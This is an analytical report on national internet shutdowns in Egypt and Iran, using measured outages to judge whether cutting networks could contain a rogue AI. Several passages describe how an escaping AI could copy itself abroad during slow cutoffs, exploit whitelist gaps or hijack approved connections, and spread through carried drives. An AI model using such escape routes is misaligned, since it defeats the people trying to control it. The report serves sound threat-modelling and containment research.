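Iran's government has already considered that exception. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, lets users connect without going through any Iranian company. On 30 September 2026 the deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026), a newsletter that reviews Iranian posts on X, gives the fullest account. *Iran targets Starlink as ‘tool of war’* (Al Jazeera, 2026) also mentions a warning by Hakami at a governance meeting in late September.

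It is unclear how firm the threat was. One widely shared version quoted him as saying that the state would be "forced to completely cut electricity", while Voice of America's Persian service reported only that such cuts could be considered. Digital Impact Lab interprets the statement as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals, and notes that no other official in its sample repeated it. That interpretation seems right, because the cut would also stop banks, hospitals, water pumps and the government's own work.

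The worry behind the threat is real, however. In January the former head of Iran's cyberspace authority, Abolhassan Firouzabadi, predicted that within two to three years governments would no longer be able to cut internet access, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's former cyber chief says internet shutdown tool will soon be beyond* (2026). In June Iran's communications minister said that traffic over Starlink and cross-border networks had equalled traffic through the country's official gateway, according to Digiato's *ترافیک استارلینک و شبکه‌های مرزی با ترافیک گیت‌وی رسمی اینترنت برابری می‌کرد* (2026).

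A power cut would be a very wasteful way to silence Starlink in Iran. Arab News' *Iran declares Starlink ‘legitimate target’ as internet blackout enters second month* gives activists' estimate of around 50,000 terminals in the country. Iran has about 90 million people, so a nationwide cut would leave some 1,800 people without power for each terminal. Many of the terminals would also keep working. A standard terminal draws 75 to 100 watts, so the home battery in the 72-hour example could run it for more than five days, and a single 400-watt solar panel with a small battery could run it for most of each day.

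As phone masts ran out of battery power, everyone else would lose their connections, including local officials and police who rely on ordinary phones. After a day without electricity, the remaining Starlink users could be better connected than much of the government that ordered the cut.

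## How governments have shut down national internet access

Governments can take a country offline while leaving its electricity on, which does far less damage than the blackout Iran's deputy communications minister described. In 2011 Egypt withdrew most of its internet routes in 20 minutes. Iran has cut its population off from the internet several times since 2019, most recently for 88 days in 2026. Researchers abroad measured these shutdowns closely, and their records help show which methods would isolate an AI and which countries could use them.

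### Four ways to cut a country off

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, including those of phone companies, universities and cloud providers. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Each announcement covers a block of neighbouring addresses, called a prefix. If a provider withdraws its announcements, routers elsewhere soon delete the routes and have nowhere to send data meant for that provider's customers. An engineer can withdraw them remotely with a few commands. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) notes that unplugging the equipment would also work, but usually requires people on site, perhaps at many sites.

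Withdrawing routes doesn't always stop data from leaving. During Egypt's cut, Dainotti and colleagues still detected traffic from Egyptian computers infected with Conficker, a worm that searches for new victims without instructions from anyone. A different group of hijacked computers around the world began a coordinated search on 31 January 2011, while Egypt was offline. The Egyptian computers in that group joined only after the routes returned, apparently because they had lost contact with their controller. Some scattered copies of a rogue AI might likewise keep acting without instructions during a shutdown, while others might wait until they regain contact.

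A more selective method is to switch off only mobile data, which street protesters rely on. In September 2022 Iran ordered three mobile operators to cut international access from about 4 pm until midnight for 13 days in a row. Home and office connections mostly stayed up, which limited the economic damage. Uganda's regulator told mobile operators to suspend public internet access before the election of January 2026, according to Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites. Some governments cut access for a few hours at a time to stop cheating in exams, as Sudan did ten times in April 2026.

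Filtering leaves the routes in place, but equipment on the provider's lines examines each packet, a small unit of data, and either passes it on or discards it. The equipment can block particular addresses, or the protocols that virtual private networks (VPNs) use to send encrypted traffic to a server abroad. It can also falsify answers from the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses. Deep packet inspection examines more of each packet's contents, for example to find the website's name, which browsers often send unencrypted when they open a secure connection.

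Libya seems to have switched from withdrawing routes to filtering traffic in the middle of a shutdown. On the night of 19 February 2011 it withdrew almost all its routes and restored them about an hour later, but hardly any traffic left the country until morning. Dainotti and colleagues think engineers set up a filter while the routes were down. A longer shutdown in March used only filtering.

With whitelisting, filtering equipment blocks everything except approved services or users. This takes the most preparation, because someone has to work out which services banks, hospitals and ministries need to reach, including foreign ones that their software depends on.

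*A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* describes how IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, detects these cuts from abroad. IODA checks public internet routing (BGP) data every five minutes. It also sends test messages (pings) to about 4.2 million blocks of addresses at least once every ten minutes and records which ones answer. Its third method, called the telescope, is to count the computers sending stray traffic to unused addresses. Companies such as Cloudflare and Kentik also measure traffic volume.

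| Method | What a user sees | What an outside observer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | Foreign sites and apps stop working, domestic ones may continue | Routes disappear from public BGP data and pings go unanswered |
| Switching off mobile data | Apps fail on the phone but work on home broadband | Traffic and ping responses fall on mobile networks only |
| Filtering | The device appears connected, but pages don't load and VPNs carry little or no data | Routes stay up while traffic falls, often along with ping responses |
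| Whitelisting | A few services work for everyone, and a few people have full access | Routes stay up, a little traffic continues, and single services recover before the rest |

None of these measurements shows whether a country's internal network is working. IODA's researchers would need to run tests inside Iran to find out, which could be very dangerous for the people involved.

### Egypt in 2011

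On 27 January 2011, two days after mass protests began against President Hosni Mubarak, his government ordered internet providers to shut down their international connections. About 23 million Egyptians used the internet at the time. At 10 pm in Cairo, 2,928 Egyptian prefixes (blocks of internet addresses) were visible from abroad. Providers withdrew 236 of them over about the next two hours, then about 2,500 within 20 minutes shortly after midnight. By 1:30 am, only 176 remained, or 6 percent.

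According to Infowarrior's *Egypt Leaves the Internet too*, a mailing-list copy of a report by the monitoring company Renesys, most customers depended on four large providers: Link Egypt, Vodafone/Raya, Telecom Egypt and Etisalat Misr. Renesys counted about 3,500 withdrawn routes, more than Dainotti and colleagues did, but both recorded an almost complete loss shortly after midnight.

One smaller provider, Noor, stayed online for another four days. Schneider (2011), in *Egypt has left the internet*, noted that Noor supplied one of the Egyptian stock exchange's four connections. It also served two large banks, and observers guessed that the government had spared it because of these customers. Late on 31 January, all 83 of Noor's prefixes disappeared almost simultaneously, and Eubanks (2011), in *Connectivity status for Egypt*, reported that the stock exchange appeared to have gone offline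 too.

During the cut, about 1 percent of the test messages that Dainotti and colleagues analysed got an answer from Egypt, compared with 16 to 17 percent on normal days. Providers began announcing their routes again at 11:29 am on 2 February, and more than 2,500 prefixes were back within 27 minutes. The cut had not stopped the protests and may have brought more people onto the streets, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

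Egypt's shutdown is the best precedent for cutting internet access quickly. But the main withdrawal of routes took about as long as copying Kimi K3.1 Pro from one data centre to another, and it followed almost two hours of smaller withdrawals. An agent watching the public routing data could have used that time to send copies abroad.

### Iran in November 2019

Iran's first nationwide cut of this kind, during protests over fuel prices, was much slower. The government told each internet provider and mobile operator to disconnect itself. According to Miaan Group's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), a report by digital rights groups and network researchers, the mobile networks disconnected first and the other providers followed separately, so the process took more than 24 hours. Some withdrew their routes, while others blocked traffic. International traffic eventually fell to 5 percent of normal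 and stayed low for about six days.

People in Iran could still use many domestic banking and government services, because these ran on the National Information Network, a state-controlled network inside the country. Madory, director of internet analysis at Kentik, mapped this network with a colleague in 2012 and describes what they found in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (2026). The network used addresses beginning with 10, which engineers worldwide reserve for private networks such as those in offices. Iranian providers carried traffic for these addresses between themselves, so a computer in one city could reach a server in another that nobody abroad could reach.

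Miaan Group describes the domestic network's performance in 2019 as inconsistent, but the network made a long shutdown more bearable for the public and therefore easier for the government to order. It would also have made the shutdown less useful against an AI, because copies inside Iran could have kept exchanging messages, moving between Iranian servers and using Iranian bank accounts.

### The hidden cut of June 2025

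During the war with Israel in June 2025, Iran blocked international traffic without withdrawing its BGP routes, so the country still appeared online in routing data. A central system at the national border applied the same rules to every provider. It let through DNS and ordinary web protocols, falsified DNS answers for foreign sites, and cut connections to forbidden ones. Traffic fell by about 90 percent, and almost none got through for more than two days, until early on 21 June. Domestic services kept running.

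Iran's government said it cut internet access to defend the country against cyberattacks and drones controlled over the internet. Its deputy communications minister, Ehsan Chitsaz, questioned the second reason because a drone that Iran had brought down used a separate satellite link. Even at the height of the shutdown, Psiphon, a free program for evading censorship, connected 1.5 million people, about a third of its usual number.

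Anonymous, Niere and colleagues happened to be testing Iran's internet filters around the time of the shutdown. *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* describes how they used several protocols to send requests naming 9,000 popular websites from a rented server in Iran to their own computer in Germany. They ran the test before the war, just before the shutdown, and after it.

| Protocol | Before the war | Just before the cut | After the cut |
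|---|---|---|---|
| QUIC, a newer protocol for fast, encrypted web traffic | 0.01% blocked | 100% | 100% |
| DNS requests sent over TCP, a less common method | 15% | 97% | 15% |
| TLS, the usual encryption for websites | 15% | 17% | 15% |

The researchers lost contact with the server on 18 June and regained it a week later. They think the authorities blocked QUIC and DNS over TCP to prepare for the cut, and that long-term measurements might therefore predict future cuts. One server can't represent every Iranian network. The war had also made connections unstable, but that instability is unlikely to have stopped every QUIC request while leaving most ordinary web traffic alone. Monitors also saw interference with QUIC on 2 January 2026, six days before the next national cut.

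Such warning signs would help hospitals and businesses prepare, but they would also give a rogue AI several days to leave the country. A government planning to use a network cut against an AI would need to test its filters regularly, so that the start of a real cut looked like another test.

### January 2026

Protests spread across Iran again in late December 2025. The authorities first slowed or cut connections in particular places, such as the area around Tehran's Grand Bazaar, and then cut access nationwide. Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) divides the nationwide shutdown into four phases.

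Iran's shutdown began on 8 January with IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. At 3:12 pm in Tehran, the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), which carries most of the country's international traffic, started withdrawing its IPv6 routes. Within about ten minutes, 98.5 percent of Iran's IPv6 address space had disappeared. Few people probably noticed, because Madory puts IPv6 at less than 1 percent of the data entering the country. Filterwatch thinks the authorities wanted to push users onto the older system, IPv4, which was easier to monitor with their inspection equipment.

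Iran's near-total blackout started at 8 pm. IPv4 traffic took more than two hours to fall almost to zero, although routes to about 98 percent of the country's IPv4 address space remained visible. Withdrawing those routes would have made all of Iran unreachable, as Egypt had been. By keeping them, the authorities could later give access to selected people and organisations. About 3 percent of networks still answered IODA's pings, either because officials had special access or because of measurement errors.

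This time the domestic network also went down, along with text messages, many phone calls and the "white" SIM cards that normally give trusted users an unfiltered connection. Filterwatch interprets this as a deliberate choice to stop all communication regardless of the cost, which it puts at 5 trillion tomans a day. Project Ainita, which studies Iranian networks, thought the cut had been rushed, according to IODA. Ainita's explanation seems more likely, at least for the SIM cards, because losing them also hurt the government, and they and the domestic network kept working in the next cut. Some of the domestic network must have stayed up or returned early, because Filterwatch reports that hundreds of thousands of people used a messaging app that depended on it.

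Whitelisting followed in mid-January. Text messages came back first, then domestic platforms, beginning with verified accounts. On 18 January Google Search and Google Images started working, while most other foreign services were still blocked. Traffic returned and vanished several times a day on 25 and 26 January, which suggests engineers were still adjusting the filters.

In the last phase, from 27 January, most networks answered pings again, but access remained restricted. On 12 February traffic was still only 59 percent of its earlier level, and YouTube use had barely recovered. The number of networks answering pings was now a poor measure of what people could do online.

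### The 88-day cut

American and Israeli air strikes on 28 February 2026 led to the longest cut. Most traffic disappeared at 07:06 UTC (10:36 am in Tehran) and the rest dropped further at 3:17 pm, according to Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* (2026). The routes again stayed up. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that the switch to the domestic network went much more smoothly than in January. Iranians could still use that network for shopping, ride-hailing and education, according to Arab News' *Iran partially restores Internet access after months-long shutdown* (2026).

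State-linked media in Iran published lists of sites that still worked. Officials and approved newsrooms kept full access to the international internet, and some other people could buy access. A "Pro Internet" plan, initially for 500 users, required a business licence and a special SIM card. It cost about 5 US cents per gigabyte, or 25 cents for sites that Iran normally blocks. Other people received text messages, apparently from the police, threatening to block their phone lines if they kept connecting to the international internet.

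The authorities struggled to control these exceptions. Approved users shared their connections, and traffic dropped on 15 March, reportedly when the government cracked down on this sharing. On 12 March, a routing problem at a large fixed-line operator had apparently disabled its filter and put its customers back online for 40 minutes. That would have been long enough for an agent to copy itself abroad. An AI could also break into an approved company's computers and use its connection until someone noticed. Whitelisting therefore spares the public some harm, but leaves openings that defenders would have to watch constantly.

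At least one organisation, the state-owned Pars Oil & Gas, also disconnected itself. From 11 January, it withdrew its internet routes every evening and restored them the next morning, presumably to protect its systems while few staff were present. It then stayed offline for the first week of the war. A company under attack by an AI agent could disconnect itself in the same way without affecting anyone else's connection.

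Internet access in Iran began to return on 26 May. NetBlocks, a monitoring group in London, counted 2,093 hours of near-total isolation and called it the longest nationwide shutdown in modern history, according to UPI's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout*. NetBlocks initially estimated that access was back to more than a third of normal, while Kentik estimated less than 10 percent, according to Zaikova's *Iran begins restoring internet access after record 2093-hour blackout*. Cloudflare later saw traffic rise to 90 percent of its level before the cut and then settle at about 59 percent, IT Brief New Zealand reported. Many platforms were still restricted in early June, according to ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026).

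| Cut | Main method | Time to take effect | What remained | Domestic services | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Routes withdrawn | 20 minutes for most | 6% of prefixes | No separate national network | 5.5 days |
| Iran, November 2019 | Routes withdrawn by each provider, some filtering | Over 24 hours | 5% of traffic | Mostly available | About 6 days |
| Iran, June 2025 | Central filtering | About 7 hours | About 10% of traffic | Available | About a week, including a slow recovery |
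| Iran, January 2026 | Filtering, with IPv6 routes withdrawn first | Just over 2 hours | Under 1% of traffic | Largely cut for about a week | Almost 3 weeks |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | Filtering and whitelisting | About 5 hours | Under 1% of traffic | Available | 88 days |

Iran's central system was much faster than ordering each provider separately to cut access, but none of Iran's shutdowns was as fast as Egypt's. Iran's engineers have become better at keeping essential services running, which matters a great deal in a long shutdown, but speed would matter more against a fast-moving AI.

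### What made these cuts possible

Iran has only two main international gateways. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) identifies them as TIC and a research institute that set up the country's first internet connection in the 1990s and still serves mainly universities. The institute's link is technically separate, and some universities briefly regained access through it on 9 January. But because there were only two gateways, the government could easily find and close this route.

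Egypt and Libya had similarly centralised networks. Dainotti and colleagues found that Egypt's connections to undersea cables all met in one building, the Ramses Exchange, which the state telecoms company controlled. Libya's two undersea cables both ended in Tripoli, and one state-owned network dominated the country. They thought the cuts depended on the small number of state-controlled organisations involved and needed no new technology. Egypt could also cut off its own users without cutting the cables that carry traffic across its territory between Europe and Asia.

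A government also needs the people who run the networks to obey. The Iranian state has some form of control over all the country's major telecoms operators, according to Aceto and colleagues. In January the Supreme National Security Council gave its order directly to TIC. The chief executive of Irancell, a large mobile operator, lost his job over the shutdown. Public reports suggested that he had resisted it, but people in the industry told Filterwatch that he had only disagreed about how to carry it out. His successor had close ties to the defence ministry.

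Iran had also been preparing since the early 2010s, when it began building its domestic network, and each shutdown gave its engineers more practice. In *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*, Prakash (2026) regards isolation as part of the government's long-term strategy. A country that had never planned for a shutdown could copy Egypt's method fairly quickly if it had few internet providers, but keeping banks and hospitals online during a shutdown of several months would be much harder.

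### Could the United States or the European Union do it?

In 2012 Jim Cowie of Renesys grouped countries by how many of their internet companies connected directly to foreign ones. He considered 61 countries to be at severe risk of disconnection because they had only one or two such companies. Egypt and Iran were in the next group, with fewer than ten. The United States and the Netherlands were among 32 countries with more than 40. He thought these would be extremely hard to disconnect.

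The United States now has more than 80 undersea cable systems, many land connections to Canada and Mexico, and over 15,000 networks that announce their own routes. No American company has a position like TIC's in Iran. The government would have to order many private firms to disconnect, check that each had complied, and find any remaining connections. Iran needed more than a day to do something similar in 2019, even though it had far fewer providers and much more control over them.

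Cutting foreign connections would also achieve less in the United States than in Iran. Iranians get many of their online services from abroad, so a filter at the border stops much of what they do online. Americans mostly use websites, cloud services and hosted AI models on servers in their own country. An AI agent in a Virginia data centre could keep attacking a hospital in Ohio after every international link was cut. Stopping it would require cutting domestic traffic too, and the United States has no separate national network to keep essential services running.

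Taking most Americans offline would be easier than cutting the United States off from the global internet. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon run the networks that nearly all American mobile phones use, and a few companies sell most home broadband. If these companies cooperated, the government could probably disconnect most households and phones within hours.

Canada had a similar outage by accident on 8 July 2022, when a mistake during a network upgrade at one company, Rogers, cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Many people couldn't pay by card or call the emergency services. Rogers staff had trouble coordinating the repair because they relied on the same network.

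An internet shutdown like this would be a poor way to stop an AI. Households usually have one home connection and their phones, whereas large data centres buy connections from several carriers and often link directly to other networks. Unless the order also covered those links, an AI agent on rented servers might stay online after most of the public had lost access.

The European Union would also have to coordinate 27 governments, each with its own providers and regulator. Hundreds of networks connect at each of the large exchange points in Frankfurt and Amsterdam, and traffic can cross many borders inside the EU without passing through a common gateway. Some members would be easier to isolate, such as Malta, which depends on a few undersea cables, mostly to Sicily.

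The EU has some experience of ordering internet providers to filter traffic. In March 2022 it banned the distribution of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, including through internet providers. Providers blocked the outlets' websites in different ways and at different times, and many users could still reach them. Blocking everything except a list of approved services, in every member state and within hours, would be a much larger task.

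With several years and enough money, either could build something closer to Iran's system. The idea is old in the United States. *Egypt Leaves the Internet (Renesys blog)* (2011), a news item on the technology site LWN, predicted that politicians would see Egypt's shutdown as support for the "internet kill switch" associated with Senator Joe Lieberman. But a central control that could disconnect a whole population would be an obvious target for hackers, including a rogue AI, and a future government could use it as Egypt and Iran did. It would be safer to spend the money preparing cloud companies and carriers to disconnect particular data centres quickly. That would not disconnect copies on home computers, but it would be faster than a national shutdown and leave almost everyone else online.

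## What AI use survives an internet shutdown

Most people who use AI use hosted models, so an internet shutdown that cut them off from the servers would immediately stop most AI use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 27.5 percent of people in the Global North and 15.4 percent in the Global South used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, which comes to roughly 1.4 billion people. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT, a hosted service.

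Local users are much harder to count, because a model on a home computer can run without contacting a server. Download figures can overstate or understate the number of users, since one person may download dozens of models and ten people may share one copy. If 20 million people regularly run an open-weight model on their own computers, which is probably a generous guess, they would be only about 1.4 percent of all AI users.

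That guess leaves out people who have a local model but didn't look for one. Apple and Google install small models on many recent phones, and some features that use them work offline. Luzia, which makes a consumer AI assistant, has added an offline mode for planes, the underground and places with no signal. Many more people may soon be able to use AI during a network cut, though mostly models far weaker than the hosted ones they are used to.

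Vajjala finds in *Why AI Requires a Resilient Internet* that the countries at greatest risk of deliberate internet disruptions also appear to be among the largest users of chatbots for news.

Iran's 88-day internet shutdown in 2026 is the best test so far. The country had more than 70 million internet users beforehand, according to Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse*. If Iranians used generative AI at the average rate for the Global South, about 14 million of them used it, nearly all through servers abroad.

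### Models already on local machines

A model saved to a device before an internet shutdown keeps working, but there is very little evidence about how many Iranians had one. AI-Radar's *Internet Blackout in Iran and Local Alternatives*, a short unsigned item from the January shutdown, mentions Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. It calls such models a "valuable resource" but describes no users and cites no source, so it is weaker evidence that anyone used local models than that they could have helped.

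Some people quite plausibly did. Both models had been free to download since spring 2025, and their usual 4-bit files are only about 8 GB and 5 GB, so a decent gaming laptop can run either.

No government can block or record a question that never leaves the computer, but the developers of Gemma and Qwen trained their models to refuse some requests. AI-Radar is therefore only partly right to argue that local models offer uncensored information, whereas ChatGPT would not help people get around the censorship. Models from early 2025 could translate a letter or explain a medicine's side effects, but they had no information about the protests or the war.

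### Models hosted inside the country

A country with its own internal network can host models on it. This would have failed in Iran for about a week in January, because the domestic network went down too. The network stayed up in the spring, and the news agency Tasnim published a list of sites that still worked. Filterwatch says the list included search engines, maps, translators, messaging apps and software downloads, but no chatbots. The translators probably used some kind of AI.

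The anonymous blogger voidr3aper-anon says in *The Wall of China Around Iran's Internet* that the Iranian company Arvan Cloud had domestic AI services ready before the January shutdown. The blogger doesn't say what these services were or whether anybody used them.

Hosting a model away from the internet isn't technically difficult. Fortune's *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (2024) describes a system that Microsoft had already deployed to handle top-secret information. With an open-weight model, a company or a group of volunteers could do the same without asking the developer. Iranian volunteers already ran servers for DeltaChat, a messaging app. Filterwatch estimates that the app had around a million active accounts during the spring cut, but could not verify the number.

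Running a chatbot takes much more computing power than delivering messages. If 1 percent of Iran's estimated 14 million AI users were active at once, they would be holding 140,000 conversations. SemiAnalysis's measurements imply that one H100 chip can handle 85 conversations at a time, so serving these users would take about 1,600 chips. US export controls make those chips hard for Iran to buy. Smaller models would need fewer chips.

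People might not trust a domestic chatbot either. Heidarkhani (2026), in *Internet shutdown pushes Iranians onto distrusted domestic apps*, reports complaints about slow speeds, censorship and possible surveillance. Many Iranians told the German broadcaster DW that they feared the security services could read messages on government-backed apps. They would have at least as much reason to worry about a chatbot, because people often tell chatbots about their health or relationships.

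A shutdown of this kind would stop much less AI use in China, where companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI serve their own models from inside the country. RFE/RL's *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* reports that Iran's deputy communications minister, Ehsan Chitsaz, said China's system depends on more than a billion people and a huge internal digital market. He did not think Iran could replicate it.

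### Foreign models on the whitelist

In January, Iran's authorities chose to restore access to hosted AI surprisingly early. Filterwatch's *A Month of Iran's Internet* (2026) lists ChatGPT among the approved foreign services in late January, along with Google, Gmail, the code-sharing site GitHub and PlayStation. Total traffic was still only about 25 percent of normal, and access varied between providers. The anonymous blogger says ChatGPT worked on mobile networks for days before it worked on home connections.

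AI-Radar and the blogger also mention the Chinese service DeepSeek, though the blogger says access to it was limited. The evidence for ChatGPT is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for DeepSeek comes from two weak accounts that may not be independent. None of the three sources reports how many people used either service.

Filterwatch thinks the whitelist was partly meant to protect the economy, since online businesses were expected to survive a blackout for only about 20 days. A government that cut the network because of a dangerous AI would choose a different list, but businesses would press it to restore the AI services they depend on. The government might reasonably restore some of these services, because their providers could still police how people used them.

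The whitelist seems to have been narrower in the spring. Factnameh's *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran* reported about 39 days into the cut that ordinary people had lost Google Search, Wikipedia and GitHub, but Digital Impact Lab reports that Google's services stayed accessible. Both could be right if access differed between providers or changed over time. It is uncertain whether most Iranians could reach ChatGPT at any point during those 88 days.

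Iranians resumed using ChatGPT soon after internet access returned. By 10 June, two weeks after the reopening began, Azerbaijan had risen to third place in a ranking of ChatGPT use because Iranian traffic was passing through it, according to Digiato's *آذربایجان با انتقال ترافیک اینترنت ایران در رده‌بندی جهانی مصرف ChatGPT* (2026).

The company that runs a hosted model can also block a country on its own. In October 2026 the ChatGPT app began telling users in Iran that it did not support their country. Gooya News's *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* (2026), citing the Iranian news agency Fars, explains that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude had been closed to Iranian addresses since their launch because of sanctions. Iran's communications ministry had found a way around ChatGPT's block, but that workaround seems to have stopped working. Such a block does far less harm than a network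 cut, but it doesn't affect open-weight models.

### Satellite terminals and other narrow links

Starlink was the most reliable way to reach the global internet from Iran for people who had a terminal. After the January cut began, SpaceX waived its fees for users in Iran and reactivated suspended accounts, so an old terminal needed only electricity to work. Owners also shared their connections with friends and relatives over the domestic network. Filterwatch thinks sharing could let each terminal serve up to 20 times as many people.

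Activists estimated that Iran had roughly 50,000 terminals. Even at that rate, these would have served a million people, or 1.4 percent of the country's internet users. The number served was probably lower, since sharing needed technical skill and a working domestic network. A terminal cost about $2,000 on the black market in March, and sometimes twice that. The Star's *How Iranians are communicating through internet blackout* reports that the police raided homes and arrested owners, and that people caught communicating with the outside world could face prison or the death penalty.

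Programs for evading censorship helped fewer people in the spring than in earlier shutdowns. One of them, Psiphon, had up to six million daily users in Iran before the shutdown and fewer than 100,000 connections by mid-March. A lawyer in Tehran told the news agency AFP that perhaps one in ten people she knew had internet access, and she thought even that was generous. Lawyers in the capital probably have better internet access than most Iranians.

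A poor connection is still good enough for using a hosted chatbot, if the provider accepts the connection, but is usually too slow to be practical for downloading a new model to run locally. One person quoted by Digital Impact Lab spent hours trying to get online and then had about ten minutes at perhaps 100 kilobytes per second. At that speed, a written answer of 1,000 tokens, which is only a few kilobytes, would arrive in a fraction of a second once the model had written it. Downloading Gemma 3 12B would take about 22 hours.

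### Carrying model files by hand

People can also copy a model from a portable drive instead of downloading it. The table compares an ordinary portable hard disk, copying at 120 megabytes per second, with that 100-kilobyte connection running uninterrupted. A cheap memory stick may be several times slower than the disk.

| Model | Size of file | Drive that can hold it | Time to copy | Time to download |
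|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 GB | 16 GB memory stick | 1 minute | 22 hours |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 20.8 GB | 32 GB memory stick | 3 minutes | 2.4 days |
| Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | 110 GB | 128 GB memory stick | 15 minutes | 13 days |
| Muse Spark Open | 493 GB | 1 TB portable drive | 1.1 hours | 57 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,400 GB | 2 TB portable drive | 3.2 hours | 162 days |

Copies can also multiply quickly. The program that runs a model fits on the same drive, and if everyone who had a model gave both to one new person each day, 1,000 copies would become about a million in ten days. The number of suitable computers would soon limit this growth, especially for the last two models in the table.

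People already distribute large files this way. For years, couriers in Cuba have carried El Paquete Semanal, a weekly collection of about a terabyte of films, apps and copied web pages, from house to house. Iranians can record files from a satellite television channel called Toosheh onto a memory stick and pass them on. The Star reports that Toosheh's operators estimated it had three million active users in 2025, and between thousands and hundreds of thousands after the January shutdown. Authorities can't tell who is receiving a broadcast, so Toosheh would be a good way to deliver a small model to many homes at once. These networks show that hand-carried models could spread during a shutdown, but they are not evidence that any did so in Iran.

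### Why agents might behave differently

The Iranian cuts were very effective against human users. Most lost their usual access to hosted AI, and the alternatives required money, skill, preparation or a willingness to risk arrest. The evidence that a similar cut would stop nearly all AI agents is much weaker.

According to the anonymous blogger, the Iranian authorities disconnected data centres early in January because people had used them to get around the 2019 shutdown. On 9 June the head of Iran's state infrastructure company said that national traffic was back to 78 percent of its late-December level, but that data centres would be reconnected only gradually, Digiato reported. An AI agent on a rented Iranian server might therefore have stayed cut off longer than a person with a phone.

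Agents have some advantages over people in a shutdown. Many Iranians gave up trying to reconnect because it was exhausting, but a program can keep trying day and night. An agent that sends short written commands also needs little data. Isik Mater of NetBlocks told AFP that even about 1 percent of Iran's normal connectivity was a large amount in absolute terms. That would easily carry an agent's messages, and monitors that measure a whole country's traffic would be unlikely to notice them.

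On the other hand, an agent needs a person's help to carry a memory stick to a neighbour or buy a satellite terminal from a smuggler. Nobody knows whether the advantages would outweigh the disadvantages, because Iran's government was trying to stop people from communicating, and the available measurements do not separate agents from everyone else.

Stopping a rogue AI would also require a more complete shutdown. A government trying to suppress protests can tolerate a few people staying online, but a single connection could be enough for a rogue AI to send a copy abroad. Even an AI company can find it hard to close every connection when it is dealing with its own models in an environment it designed. According to Ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* (2026), OpenAI began training its advanced models in a closed environment with saved copies of web pages after a series of incidents with its agents,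 but acknowledged that it could not yet disconnect the infrastructure from the internet completely.

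## Shutting down the internet or electronics worldwide

Disconnecting one country from the internet does not stop copies of an AI running elsewhere. Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, asked whether the United States could stop such an AI everywhere, alone and at short notice. He concluded that neither shutting down the global internet nor destroying electronics with nuclear explosions in space was likely to work. He thought AI tools that would compete with the rogue AI for computers or delete it were somewhat more likely to succeed, although these are speculative and might escape control themselves.

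### How far a rogue AI could spread

Vermeer leaves out narrower measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, because they don't reach the whole world. He also assumes that the AI has spread across the globe or soon will, and that somebody has established that it is an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. Gruetzemacher reviewed the paper before publication, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

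Experts disagree about whether an AI could spread this far. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that this was "completely unrealistic" because the smartest models need massive data centres and very few computers in the world can host them.

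Thickstun is only partly right. Serving millions of users takes a data centre, but one large server can run even Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Nvidia has sold millions of data-centre chips. He also said he would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that models could replicate themselves on other systems, and the tests by Air, Volkov and colleagues provide some.

His point about hardware still matters, because nearly all of those servers are in data centres whose owners a government can contact. If an AI can run only there, disconnecting those sites would be much better than disconnecting everyone. A worldwide cut makes sense only against an AI that is dangerous even on ordinary computers, or one that has taken over more data centres than anyone can deal with one at a time.

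### Persuading the backbone networks

Small internet providers pay larger ones to carry their traffic to the rest of the world. The dozen or so backbone companies at the top, known as Tier 1 networks, reach the entire internet by exchanging traffic with one another for free. If they all withdrew their BGP routes at once, Vermeer expects that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable.

The United States would need to control almost all these companies at once. Nobody publishes an official list, but the companies usually named include AT&T, Verizon and Lumen in the United States, Arelion in Sweden, NTT in Japan and Tata Communications in India. Vermeer thinks most of them are probably outside the United States. If only the American companies obeyed, the country might cut itself off while the rest of the world stayed connected.

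An accident in August 2020 gives some idea of what happens when one backbone fails. A faulty filter at CenturyLink, now Lumen, broke the connections between the company's routers. CenturyLink also kept announcing routes that its customers were trying to withdraw, so other networks kept sending it traffic it could not deliver. Cloudflare measured a 3.5 percent fall in global traffic. The other backbones were working normally, so losing all of them would be far worse. But a shutdown that missed several large ones might leave much of the internet running.

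Vermeer also assumes that routing would stop soon after the government gained control. This seems realistic for a single company, since a mistake by Facebook's engineers in October 2021 took its services offline within minutes. It is less certain across many companies, because monitoring systems would detect such a large change and some networks might automatically reverse it or filter it out.

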